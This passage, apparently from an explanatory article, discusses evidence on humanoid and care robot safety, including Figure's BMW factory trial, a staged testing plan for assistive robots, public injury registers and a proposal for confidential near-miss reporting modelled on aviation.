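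Figure's earlier robot worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025 and moved more than 90,000 metal parts. BMW describes extra barriers and partitions, which are a good way to protect workers but mean the trial provides little evidence about contact with people. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots that reported benefits for depression and quality of life. The studies covered many kinds of robot and don't establish that the new humanoids can safely provide personal care.

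To test a robot that helps people stand up, a cautious maker could start with dummies, then move to healthy volunteers in harnesses, and then to a few frail people with a therapist beside them. The robot would help people in their homes only after these tests, at first with an operator watching. Before each stage, the maker should decide which results would stop the trial.

Public registers already include some robot injuries. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including surgical robots. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems, some of them robots, caused harm or nearly did. Neither register records how long the machines worked without an incident, so they can't show how often injuries happen.

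Aviation has a better model for near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. With a similar scheme for home robots, if one company's robot dropped a cup into the sink, another company could use the report to train its own robots to grip cups more securely.
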